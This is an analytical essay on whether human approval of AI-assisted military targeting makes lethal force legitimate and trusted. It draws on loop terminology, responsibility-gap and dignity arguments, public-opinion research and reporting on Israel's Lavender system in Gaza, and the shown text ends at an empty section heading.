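# Human approval of lethal force, public trust and the legitimacy of military AI

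## Human approval, legitimacy and trust: what the words mean

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for targets, to rank the results and, with some weapons, to carry out the attack. Every regional command of the American military uses one such platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Governments and companies often respond to public unease about these systems by assuring people that a human makes the final decision.

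Human sign-off means a person's explicit authorisation of a particular strike or target before anyone uses force. People claim both that sign-off makes the public more willing to accept AI-enabled weapons and that it makes the killing itself more rightful. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, but public debate tends to treat them as one, partly because "control", "legitimacy" and "trust" each have more than one meaning. The speed of AI targeting has made the dispute more pressing. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a hearing in Washington on that concern.

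### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a farmhouse, and the truck may be carrying a rocket launcher. The film reaches a headquarters along with satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted calls, far more than the staff can review. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told the military news site Task & Purpose that his command was often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. AI is first used at this stage, when software trained on earlier images flags the truck as a likely launcher.

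Next, somebody has to nominate the truck, meaning propose it as a target. Software can do much of this too. In *The End of the Loop*, the American army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) gives the example of the Gospel, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza. It uses incoming intelligence to recommend targets to an analyst, and the army's stated goal is for its recommendations to fully match the identifications humans make. In earlier conflicts Israel often ran out of good targets, but with AI its staff could prepare new ones faster than its forces attacked them.

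Officers then check that the nominated truck is what the analyst thinks it is. Military lawyers advise on whether an attack would be lawful: whether the truck is a military objective, and whether the likely harm to the people in the farmhouse would be excessive compared with the military gain. A mistake at this stage can kill civilians however well everyone performs afterwards. According to a Pentagon manual described in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), carelessness here can, in extreme cases, also set back the whole strategy of the United States and its allies.

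If the target passes, planners match a weapon to it, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, a crew carries it out and analysts assess the damage. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff go through a similar sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) in much less time.

AI can now assist at most of these points. At a 2020 American demonstration that DiNapoli describes, a ground station called TITAN merged the sensor data, a program called Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM paired targets with weapons. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a reposted news report, an unnamed defence official said that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, might also rank a list of targets and recommend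 which to strike first, with humans vetting the recommendations. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and cited in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026).

So several people may have acted before the truck explodes. The analyst accepted the nomination, the lawyer advised, the commander approved, and perhaps the crew confirmed the target before releasing the weapon. A spokesman who mentions "a human decision" could mean any of these people. Strictly, only the commander and the crew can authorise the strike. But the commander depends on the earlier work. The commander's screen shows a location, a label ("launcher") and a proposed weapon, and software may have produced all three.

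### Decision support, autonomous weapons and "the loop"

The programs in the farmhouse example are decision-support systems, which propose targets or attack options for a human to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input once activated. That definition follows the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but it has not settled the matter, even in Washington. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what the term means.

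Officials and scholars usually describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, and on the loop if they can watch the system and stop it. If the human is off the loop (or "out of" it), nobody takes part in the attack once the system is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to American categories. A weapon with a human in the loop is "semi-autonomous" and attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. One approval can therefore cover several attacks on a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not attacks on every tank of a given model. A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

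A single machine can fit all three descriptions. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can run with an operator who authorises firing, with an operator who only supervises, or on its own.

Whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli draws a comparison with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers driving as a whole, but on the loop if it covers only the spacing between cars. Military cases are open to the same dispute, and some parties have an interest in the outcome. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, recounts the case of the Kargu-2, a small drone that hovers over an area and then explodes into a target. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack militias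 without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs its missions in full, on the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Before the panel's report, STM had advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes.

### Meaningful human control

The loop terms describe a person's position, but not how well that person understands the attack or how much they could do about it. Campaigners and diplomats have used the phrase "meaningful human control" for this since the British group Article 36 presented it to a United Nations meeting of experts in 2014. At its core, it requires a human to understand a use of force, be able to change it and answer for it. Article 36 contrasted this with an imaginary operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. This operator is in the loop by any definition but lacks meaningful control over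 the attack.

States have never agreed on a full definition of meaningful human control, and the proposals DiNapoli collects vary in how much they require. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, wants a commander who is fully aware of the target area, thinks actively about the particular attack, has enough time to do so, and can call the attack off quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, a tested weapon and a trained operator. Unlike the other proposals, the center's does not require the ability to intervene after launch. DiNapoli himself requires even less, considering control generally meaningful if a human can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. Careful design and testing can, in his view, provide part of that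 ability before the weapon is fielded.

Real operators often fall between the commander in the strict definition and the man with the button. Bode's research on air-defence systems found that the human in or on the loop may have only a couple of seconds to decide. Such operators have little to do for long stretches, then must act immediately on a system's output, though they may not understand how it works.

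The United States has declined to adopt "meaningful human control" and instead uses a phrase with a different meaning, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise that judgment, and officials have called "appropriate" a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the setting. A person may exercise the judgment before deployment, by assessing the area and deciding to use a weapon that then operates by itself. The Congressional Research Service (2026) states that the requirement does not mean a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the phrase had remained ambiguous since the first version of the Defense Department's directive in 2012.

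Loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2 show how much the standards can differ. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can stay in the air for fifteen minutes to six hours, and the exact target may be unknown at launch. If a commander studies the area, judges that only enemy troops are in it, and launches a munition with permission to attack whatever matches its target profile, that could well satisfy the American phrase. But nobody would have approved the particular target, and if nobody could recall the munition, the robot arms control committee would deny that anyone had meaningful control of it. The man with the button, by contrast, approves every shot but has no control under any of the definitions.

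### Two senses of legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a use of force is rightful, and surveys can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the use of force is rightful by moral or legal standards, whatever anyone believes. Only argument, supported by evidence about what happened, can settle that question. The philosopher Peter Asaro, for example, holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed human is responsible for it and has had enough time to deliberate. This is a normative claim, so opinion polls cannot confirm or refute it.

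French and American drone strikes in Africa show how a strike's perceived legitimacy can differ from its moral justification. According to *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, a survey-based article on American drone policy, both countries used the same type of drone against the same kind of enemy, with similar results, including civilian deaths. Yet the French strikes received 60 per cent less media coverage, and some commentators defended them as necessary for regional security while others faulted the American strikes for needless harm. Press coverage is only a rough guide to public opinion, but a survey experiment conducted for the article in March 2021 suggests why opinion might differ. Respondents judged strikes more legitimate when the country carrying them out seemed to be under outside control. They could also absolve a country of moral blame for civilian deaths when it used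 drones for limited battlefield purposes under multilateral constraint. Oversight by other countries might be a good moral reason to think better of a strike if it led to more careful targeting. But the experiment suggests that the mere appearance of oversight, which is not a good moral reason, may be enough to change opinion.

Human sign-off could work in the same way. An announcement that an officer approved the strike on the truck might reassure people even if the officer had glanced at the screen for three seconds. An hour of careful deliberation might make the strike much more defensible, but it would not change public opinion if nobody outside the headquarters heard about it.

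### Trust in the machine, trust in its users

Trust needs a similar distinction. Someone who trusts a system's reliability expects it to identify the right object and work as its makers intend. Someone who trusts the people using it expects operators, commanders and governments to use it competently and lawfully, and to admit when something goes wrong. A person can have one kind of trust without the other. A villager may fear a drone because he believes it never misses, while a citizen of the country that launched it may trust the air force but not the drone's software.

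Human sign-off doesn't change how often the software mistakes farm trucks for launchers. It makes the whole arrangement more reliable only if the person who signs catches some of those mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can prevent this. So can the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice or decision even when it is as good as a human's or better. Trust in the software's users can rise even if the reviewer catches nothing, because there is a person who can take the blame.

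### Whose judgment counts

"The public" in these debates usually means the public at home, whose opinion can widen or limit a government's options. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries about military AI. Americans and Britons who had more trust in the United States also tended to support military AI more. Opinions about the technology may therefore depend in large part on opinions about the country that owns it.

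Allies also judge military AI by their own rules. Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, whose officers may serve beside British and American forces. Soldiers are at risk when the systems fail, because they have to work with them and live near them. Two of the air-defence failures that Bode studied were friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

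People under attack may see no difference between a strike that a human approved and one that nobody did, but their opinion can still change policy. Pakistan's president may have welcomed American drone strikes in 2004, but he later withdrew his consent, and the public was outraged when Barack Obama expanded the campaign. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* credits the backlash with encouraging Obama to approve strikes only when it was nearly certain that no civilians would die. Researchers can seldom poll people under attack, and Jungherr and his colleagues surveyed nobody in Pakistan, Gaza or Iran.

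## The case that a human decision makes lethal force legitimate

Opponents of autonomous weapons have argued this view most fully, and they claim less for human approval than official assurances tend to. They hold that a killing in war is rightful only if a human decided on it, but not that a human decision is enough. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, calls a human's part in the decision "a necessary, but not a sufficient requirement", since a person without training, information or time may add nothing. In its strongest form, then, the view is that an officer with training, information and time gives a strike a legitimacy that no machine could, however accurate.

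People who argue that a human decision makes lethal force legitimate give four reasons. The officer who decides can answer for the deaths, care about nearby civilians, and treat the target as a human being, and is also an official whom citizens can hold to account.

### Someone to answer for the deaths

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this deliberately, not because of a targeting error or confused orders, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow, a philosopher who later helped Asaro found the robot arms control committee, asked whom we should try when an AI does it.

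Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. If they warned the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Sparrow accepts that, with existing weapons, we can hold the commander responsible, as we do an artillery officer when a shell lands in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Holding the machine responsible would mean being able to punish it, so it would have to be capable of suffering, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine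 will ever meet that test. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do.

Later writers call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, trace the argument to an old principle that blame requires control. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

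Sparrow thinks the gap makes such weapons wrong to use, because a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death. He believes we owe our enemies at least this much, and that without it we would be killing them like vermin. A dead soldier's relatives are also entitled to know who killed him and why. In practical terms, courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame, or that leaves an officer to be punished for something he did not control.

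When Sparrow contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, an American programme to build a largely robotic army, the manager insisted that an operator would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow agreed that this would avoid the dilemma in the short to medium term, but he expected faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push armies to let the machines fire on their own. He also noticed that a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see the sky only as icons that software has labelled friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. The commander who sees a truck labelled "launcher" is in much the same position.

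The main reply is that armies solved this problem long ago. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that a military hierarchy already spreads responsibility over several levels, with civilian leaders limiting what officers may do and officers limiting what privates may do. If an autonomous weapon has a place in that hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can be held responsible for the harm it does, at least where they failed to do what was needed to prevent it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thinks our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign the blame, and Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that some human will almost always be plainly responsible for having deployed the weapon. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, notes that the US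 Navy relieves a captain of command when her ship collides with another through negligence, even if she was asleep in her cabin. Filler argues that if armies treat AI differently, that is a deliberate or negligent choice on their part.

Criminal law holds commanders responsible for less than the navy does. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, explained in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. He may not understand a weapon's programming well enough to be liable on those terms. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) raises the same worry, that nobody is definitively responsible when the decision is split between machine, developers and operators. Heyns suggested remedies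 such as naming the responsible person in advance, or recording every lethal use and reviewing the footage afterwards.

Schulzke's reply works well against careless deployment but less well against Sparrow's own example, where everybody may have taken care, though that example is also far from any weapon now in service. If Schulzke is right, however, accountability doesn't require anybody to approve each strike, because whoever decided to deploy the weapon is already answerable. Approving the particular strike might make it easier to identify the right person, but it could also make it easier to blame the wrong one. Kneer and Christen warn that people who badly want somebody to punish may blame users who took every precaution.

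### Care for civilians

A person who cares about civilians may prevent some of their deaths, whereas blame comes only afterwards. Asaro argues that the law of armed conflict depends on such people, because only someone who can weigh lives can apply its rules on protecting civilians.

His main example is the test for when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, their act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. Suppose a man walks out of the farmhouse towards the truck, carrying a metal tube. To apply the test, an officer has to judge what the tube is, what the man means to do with it and perhaps whether somebody is forcing him. Asaro doesn't think a program can reduce this to sorting people into two categories. Even if it sorted them correctly, it would not have considered the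 lives at stake before taking them, as the law requires. The rule on excessive harm raises a similar difficulty, since lawyers explain it with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith", and Heyns found it unclear whether anybody could translate those into software.

A person who cares may also use less force than the law permits. Soldiers sometimes show what Heyns called "some measure of grace and compassion", whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum will never exceed it. Filler, who disagrees with much of the case against military AI, accepts this point. He writes that machines don't seek revenge but can't recognise mercy either.

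Heller (2023) objects that these critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well and feels no rage or panic. Decades of psychological research show that real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat, and Heller expects autonomous weapons to obey the law better than human soldiers ever have. Heyns himself conceded much of this, noting that robots do not rape and would not normally kill out of fear or spite. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once, but a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

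Asaro's answer is that if software can distinguish civilians from fighters better than an officer can, it should advise the officer rather than replace the officer. Remote control has already taken many operators out of danger, which removes some of the fear that causes mistakes. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous killing, warns that routine, officially authorised killing by machine weakens the moral restraint of the people who use it. That is a reason to distrust predictions of more humane war, although people who approve strikes all day could presumably lose their restraint in the same way.

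Advice to an officer protects civilians only if the officer and the software together do at least as well as the software alone. If the officer overrules good advice often enough, more civilians will die. Asaro accepts that, since he wants a human to review any automated decision to kill, even one "measurably better than human performance". Civilian safety can't justify review in that case, so he needs another reason why a human should decide even when this makes the outcome worse.

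### Human dignity

According to the dignity argument, every person has a worth that forbids others to treat them as a mere object. A killer can avoid treating the victim this way only by understanding what it means to take a life and deciding that the circumstances warrant it. A machine has no such understanding, so on this view a machine that decides to kill treats its victim as an object, even if it chooses its targets well. Rosert and Sauer write in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the machine reduces the victim to a "data point".

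Heyns wrote that it might be "inherently wrong" to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He saw that this argument, if sound, would override all others. The prospect, he wrote, calls to mind "some kind of mechanized pesticide". Asaro draws his version of the argument from the law. He says a person facing a court has a right to question whether a rule fits the case, and to appeal to another human's understanding. People under attack cannot argue with the commander, but the commander can ask on their behalf whether the rule fits. Asaro believes that killing without asking this is arbitrary.

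The argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Rosert and Sauer think campaigners should put it first for that reason, and because it is tactically stronger than their usual one. Campaigners have mostly said that autonomous weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians, a claim that better technology could one day make false.

Critics object that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer reply that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the law of war could hardly do without them. That seems a sufficient answer. Critics also object that victims are equally dead whether a human or a machine chose to kill them. Rosert and Sauer answer that the difference matters to the person dying, and even more to the society that does the killing. The claim about society is easier to accept, because many victims of an air strike will never know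 whether a human or a machine chose them.

The dignity argument is harder to defend when autonomous weapons are compared with other weapons. Sharkey (2018) observes that some other weapons also compromise dignity, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers in the way accepted weapons do. A response, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls that difference illusory. The objection is plausible, because a gunner who shells a square on a map also kills people whom nobody has looked at. Sparrow admitted that the philosophical foundations of the case against autonomous weapons were weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, but still thought them strong enough to support a ban. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*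 leaves open whether such weapons could ever meet a basic standard of respect.

A possible defense of the gunner is that he at least decided that whoever was in that square could die. But a commander who studies an area and then launches a loitering munition into it makes the same sort of decision. If that is enough for dignity, dignity doesn't require a human to approve each target. If it isn't, much ordinary artillery fire is also wrong. Defenders of the argument can accept either conclusion, though the second would forbid far more than most of them want.

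If the argument works, it requires more than formal approval. An untrained person who approves a stream of targets on a screen "may be no better than an automaton", in Asaro's words, and the argument holds that an automaton's consideration is not enough.

### Officials whom citizens can question

Armed forces kill on behalf of their citizens, who need some way of finding out why. Asaro notes that every level of an army, from the commander-in-chief down to the private, has a human who holds authority and can answer for its use. An officer may pass authority on to another person, whom he must then supervise, but not to a machine that can't answer for anything. Asaro concludes that human officials must make the final decision when a state rules on somebody's rights, above all the right to life.

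Kneer and Christen describe the result of leaving the decision to software as a "public accountability gap", in which citizens can't get an explanation for what a public agency has decided. A parliamentary committee can ask an officer why he thought a truck was a launcher and whether he considered a nearby farmhouse. If software made the decision, the committee could learn what data went in and what came out, but no official would have weighed the decision.

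Human decisions are also supposed to make citizens take war seriously. Heyns feared that people whose machines did the fighting would lose interest and leave the use of force as "a largely financial or diplomatic question". He pointed out that leaders who had personally made the central decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. They also had other reasons to found it, so this is thin evidence. Heyns told the council that "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Rosert and Sauer have a similar fear about societies in which no soldier has to live with having killed.

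Machines would not necessarily leave citizens worse informed. Filler argues that human judgment in combat has always been hard to reconstruct, whereas a computer can record what information it used and which options it rejected. He adds that accountability still requires a person who must answer for what the record shows. A human decision made in secret gives citizens neither a record nor accountability. Pilots and operators have approved drone strikes one by one for years, yet Heyns thought that drones had already begun to distance the public from war. Filler also describes a "moral car wash", in which leaders pass a decision through so many layers of computation and procedure that the violence no longer feels like their own. An officer's approval could easily become another layer. This argument therefore supports human approval only where the public can learn who approved a strike and on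 what grounds.

### The public conscience

Campaigners have tried to give these moral arguments legal force with the Martens Clause, which appears in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When no treaty explicitly prohibits a weapon, the clause requires states to take account of the "dictates of the public conscience" and the "principles of humanity" in judging whether the weapon is lawful.

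Campaigners argue that the Martens Clause covers autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically forbids them. They say that most people oppose these weapons, many because they think it immoral for a machine to kill, and conclude that the weapons offend the public conscience and states should ban them. Human Rights Watch used a 26-country poll, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to call for a treaty. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a campaigner's account of the movement's beginnings, describes "almost universal repugnance" as the movement's potential "engine". The same writer wanted a "Principle of Human Control" declared as a new principle that existing law did not necessarily imply, but Asaro thinks the law has always contained it.

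At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in 2014, opponents of a ban answered that public opinion is a poor guide to conscience because it is fickle, easy to manipulate, and might reflect self-interest or fears based on hype. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who attended as a consultant to Article 36, proposed testing this. Her essay for Good Authority took no side on how much the clause should count, but argued that if it counts at all, researchers can measure the public conscience and test whether it rests on principles of humanity or on something else.

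Her own evidence was a survey in which the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and why, in their own words. Most opposed the weapons, and three of the four most common themes in the opponents' answers were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Very few mentioned a robot uprising. One opponent wrote, "Sometimes in war it is better to lose ground but save one's soul." Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and hardly any respondents thought the weapons might reduce war crimes.

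Carpenter's results are a fairly good answer to the charge of hype, at least for Americans at that time, but one survey can't show whether opinion is fickle. It's also hard to separate conscience from beliefs about technology. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, distinguishes "contingent" concerns, which better technology could remove, from "non-contingent" ones, which would remain. The fear that a robot will mistake a farmer for a fighter is a contingent moral concern, which might disappear if the robot proved better than a soldier at telling them apart. If most opposition is of this kind, the public conscience could one day favour the machines. Rosert and Sauer's more immediate worry is that lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause means, so relying on it may only start another legal dispute.

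The argument also shows less about human approval than it may seem to, because a person can oppose autonomous weapons and still think that a strike an officer approved was a crime.

### From sign-off to legitimacy

A spokesman who tells the public that a human makes the final decision is relying on practical claims as well as moral ones. For approval to make strikes both accepted and rightful, each of the following has to be true:

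1. People want a human to make the decision.
2. They still want this when it makes strikes less accurate.
3. Knowing that a human decided gives them more trust in the strike, and tells them whom to blame if it goes wrong.
4. The human who approves strikes stops some of the wrong ones.
5. The promise of human approval binds whoever makes it, whether a government or a company such as Anthropic, which has refused to let its AI be used in fully autonomous weapons.
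6. The public can see whether the promise was kept.

Surveys can test the first three claims. The second matters because if people prefer human decisions only while machines make more mistakes than humans, a government would have little reason to keep humans involved once the machines improved. The fourth concerns what happens inside a headquarters. If it is false, human approval may calm the public without protecting anybody in the farmhouse.

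The moral arguments depend on these claims to different degrees. The argument from care fails if the approving officer never stops a wrong strike. The dignity argument could still hold in that case if the officer really considered the lives at stake. Sparrow's argument holds only if the officer has enough control over the strike to deserve the blame for it. Accountability to citizens depends most on the last two claims, because the public has no one to question if the government can quietly drop its promise or if nobody can check whether it is kept.

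## The objection that approval only gives the appearance of judgment

If the officer approves the strike on the truck after a few seconds and the truck turns out to belong to a farmer, a spokesman can still truthfully say that a human made the final decision. Critics think such assurances mislead people into believing that somebody judged the strike, when the officer only authorised it. They object to armed forces taking credit for a judgment that nobody made, but they aren't asking for machines to decide alone.

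### Villar's argument

Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, gives a legal version of the objection. She thinks Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons may be ethically valuable, but that it seems to imply that human authorisation of a strike is the main safeguard. She responds by distinguishing control, which means that a human can step in before it is too late, from judgment, which means working out whether an attack is lawful in the circumstances. An officer with a veto has some control even if he has no idea whether the target is a fighter.

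Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Force is legitimate only if the people using it take due care to spare civilians.
2. When a target is ambiguous, due care requires them to judge it in its context.
3. A target profile produced by a machine withholds that context from the person reviewing it.
4. So a person who approves such profiles cannot take due care, and the approval does not make the strike legitimate.

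Villar supports the first premise with research on perceived legitimacy, which found that civilians regard soldiers as legitimate only if they see them taking due care. But she draws the normative conclusion that decision-support systems "should not be granted social legitimacy", whatever people think of them. The argument is stronger if the first premise is normative too. She could base that premise on the law, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian. The research on perception then explains why even approval without real judgment can be useful to an army.

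She also believes that armies have turned to decision-support systems to win acceptance for controversial weapons. She herself mentions a plainer motive, which is that armies collect more data than their staff can read. Her objection doesn't depend on the claim about motives, because an assurance can mislead people even if nobody meant it to.

The second premise is fairly secure, as Asaro's example of the man with the metal tube suggests. Some targets, such as a column of tanks in open desert, need much less context to judge, and Villar's argument has little force in those cases.

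Her third premise is that the software sorts through satellite images, phone signals and other data, picks out features its training has made it treat as relevant, and suggests people or objects that share them. Those features may have nothing to do with the legal test. The reviewer receives what Villar calls "weaponized data", a target ready for attack, without the circumstances that would give the data meaning. She concludes that these systems can damage human judgment as much as autonomous weapons do. Autonomous weapons make people judge too early, before they know the circumstances, while decision support lets them judge at the right time but gives them the wrong material.

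### Whether a reviewer can get enough context

Villar states the third premise too strongly. Officers who approve strikes have always relied on files that other people prepared, and some reviewers of those files catch mistakes. Cox, an academic who spent seven years as a military lawyer, wrote in a comment beneath Elliott (2024), *Expedient or Reckless?*, that he had reviewed thousands of target files. On several occasions, he said, a concern he raised averted a strike that he was sure would have killed civilians.

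Human analysts presumably compiled most of Cox's files, and a reviewer can ask an analyst why he suspects the man with the tube. Software often can't give a useful answer. But the reviewer can look beyond the profile by watching the original film, reading the intercepts or asking for another drone pass. Elliott, a war crimes researcher who is highly critical of Israel's bombing of Gaza, accepts this and compares targeting software to a specialised search engine, whose results could be a useful starting point if an army had enough analysts to investigate each one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, also allows that AI could improve targeting, but concludes that the Israeli military used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

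A more defensible premise is that a reviewer lacks context when there is nothing to consult besides the profile, or no time to consult it. Even a reviewer with plenty of time may see a launcher in the film because the software has already labelled it one, and experiments can measure how often that happens. But under the revised premise, Villar's objection depends on how a particular headquarters works, so it could apply to one army and not another, or to the same army only in the first weeks of a war.

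### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. He wrote the investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which shared the findings with the Guardian. According to John's CNN report, *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*, Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officials.

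Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, summarises the officials' account of how Lavender worked. The system learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives from photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social connections. Its training data also included some civil defence workers. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point as many as 37,000 people were on the list of potential targets.

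According to a passage of the investigation that Longreads (2024) reproduced, officers had sweeping permission to adopt the list without having to find out why the machine had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising the bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours.

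Abraham's sources, as Ynet recounts, said that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that 90 per cent were accurate. If the same error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking each target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

Abraham's sources said the army often bombed these men at home and accepted the deaths of as many as 15 or 20 other people for each junior operative. Some of its software also often misjudged how many people were in the building. A reviewer would have needed an accurate count to judge whether the expected harm was excessive.

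The sources for this evidence are anonymous, and Meyer wrote that Fortune could not verify their accounts. In a later podcast, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. However, the 20-second figure is one person's description of their own habit, not an average for the army. Another Israeli intelligence official had earlier told the news site Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation noted. That statement makes hurried review more credible but does not show how common it was.

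### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the allegations. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) call Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. They say that nobody can be treated as a target solely because they appear in the database. A trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander makes the final decision after considering legal and humanitarian advice. IDF procedures also require a separate estimate of civilian harm for every strike. The military gave much the same answer after the release of the film *NAZA*, in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

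If officers followed these procedures, they did much of what Villar asks for. But the IDF statement mostly describes what the rules require. It gives no figures for how long reviews took in the autumn of 2023 or how many nominations the reviewers rejected. Having a commander make every final decision rebuts only the charge that a machine chose whom to kill, because a commander who trusted an analyst's 20-second check also made the final decision.

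Elliott thinks the two accounts are compatible, because the IDF describes how the tools and procedures were designed and Abraham's sources describe how officers used them under pressure. He points to two Israeli academics who defend the system, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan. They say that Lavender's output is only a preliminary step before lawyers and senior intelligence officers analyse proposed targets more carefully, and Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes send a target back. Elliott suspects that this second step became a formality after the attacks of 7 October 2023.

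Elliott's evidence is the pace of the bombing. By its own count, the military attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were available at any one time, which he considers far too few. His figures would still allow nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target, which is hurried but much longer than 20 seconds. Cox objected that not every file needs a lawyer and that Elliott had put too much faith in unnamed sources. He thought it just as reasonable that the IDF cared about the law and used technology to follow it better. The pace alone can't settle the disagreement, since the army had probably approved some of the targets before the war. Outsiders can rarely see the review itself, in Gaza or in the 2026 strikes on Iran.

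Still, if Abraham's sources are right, Gaza is a clear case of approval without judgment. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI gave the bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". That appearance depended on people approving the strikes, because a lawyer cannot defend a computer-generated list as a decision.

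### The moral crumple zone

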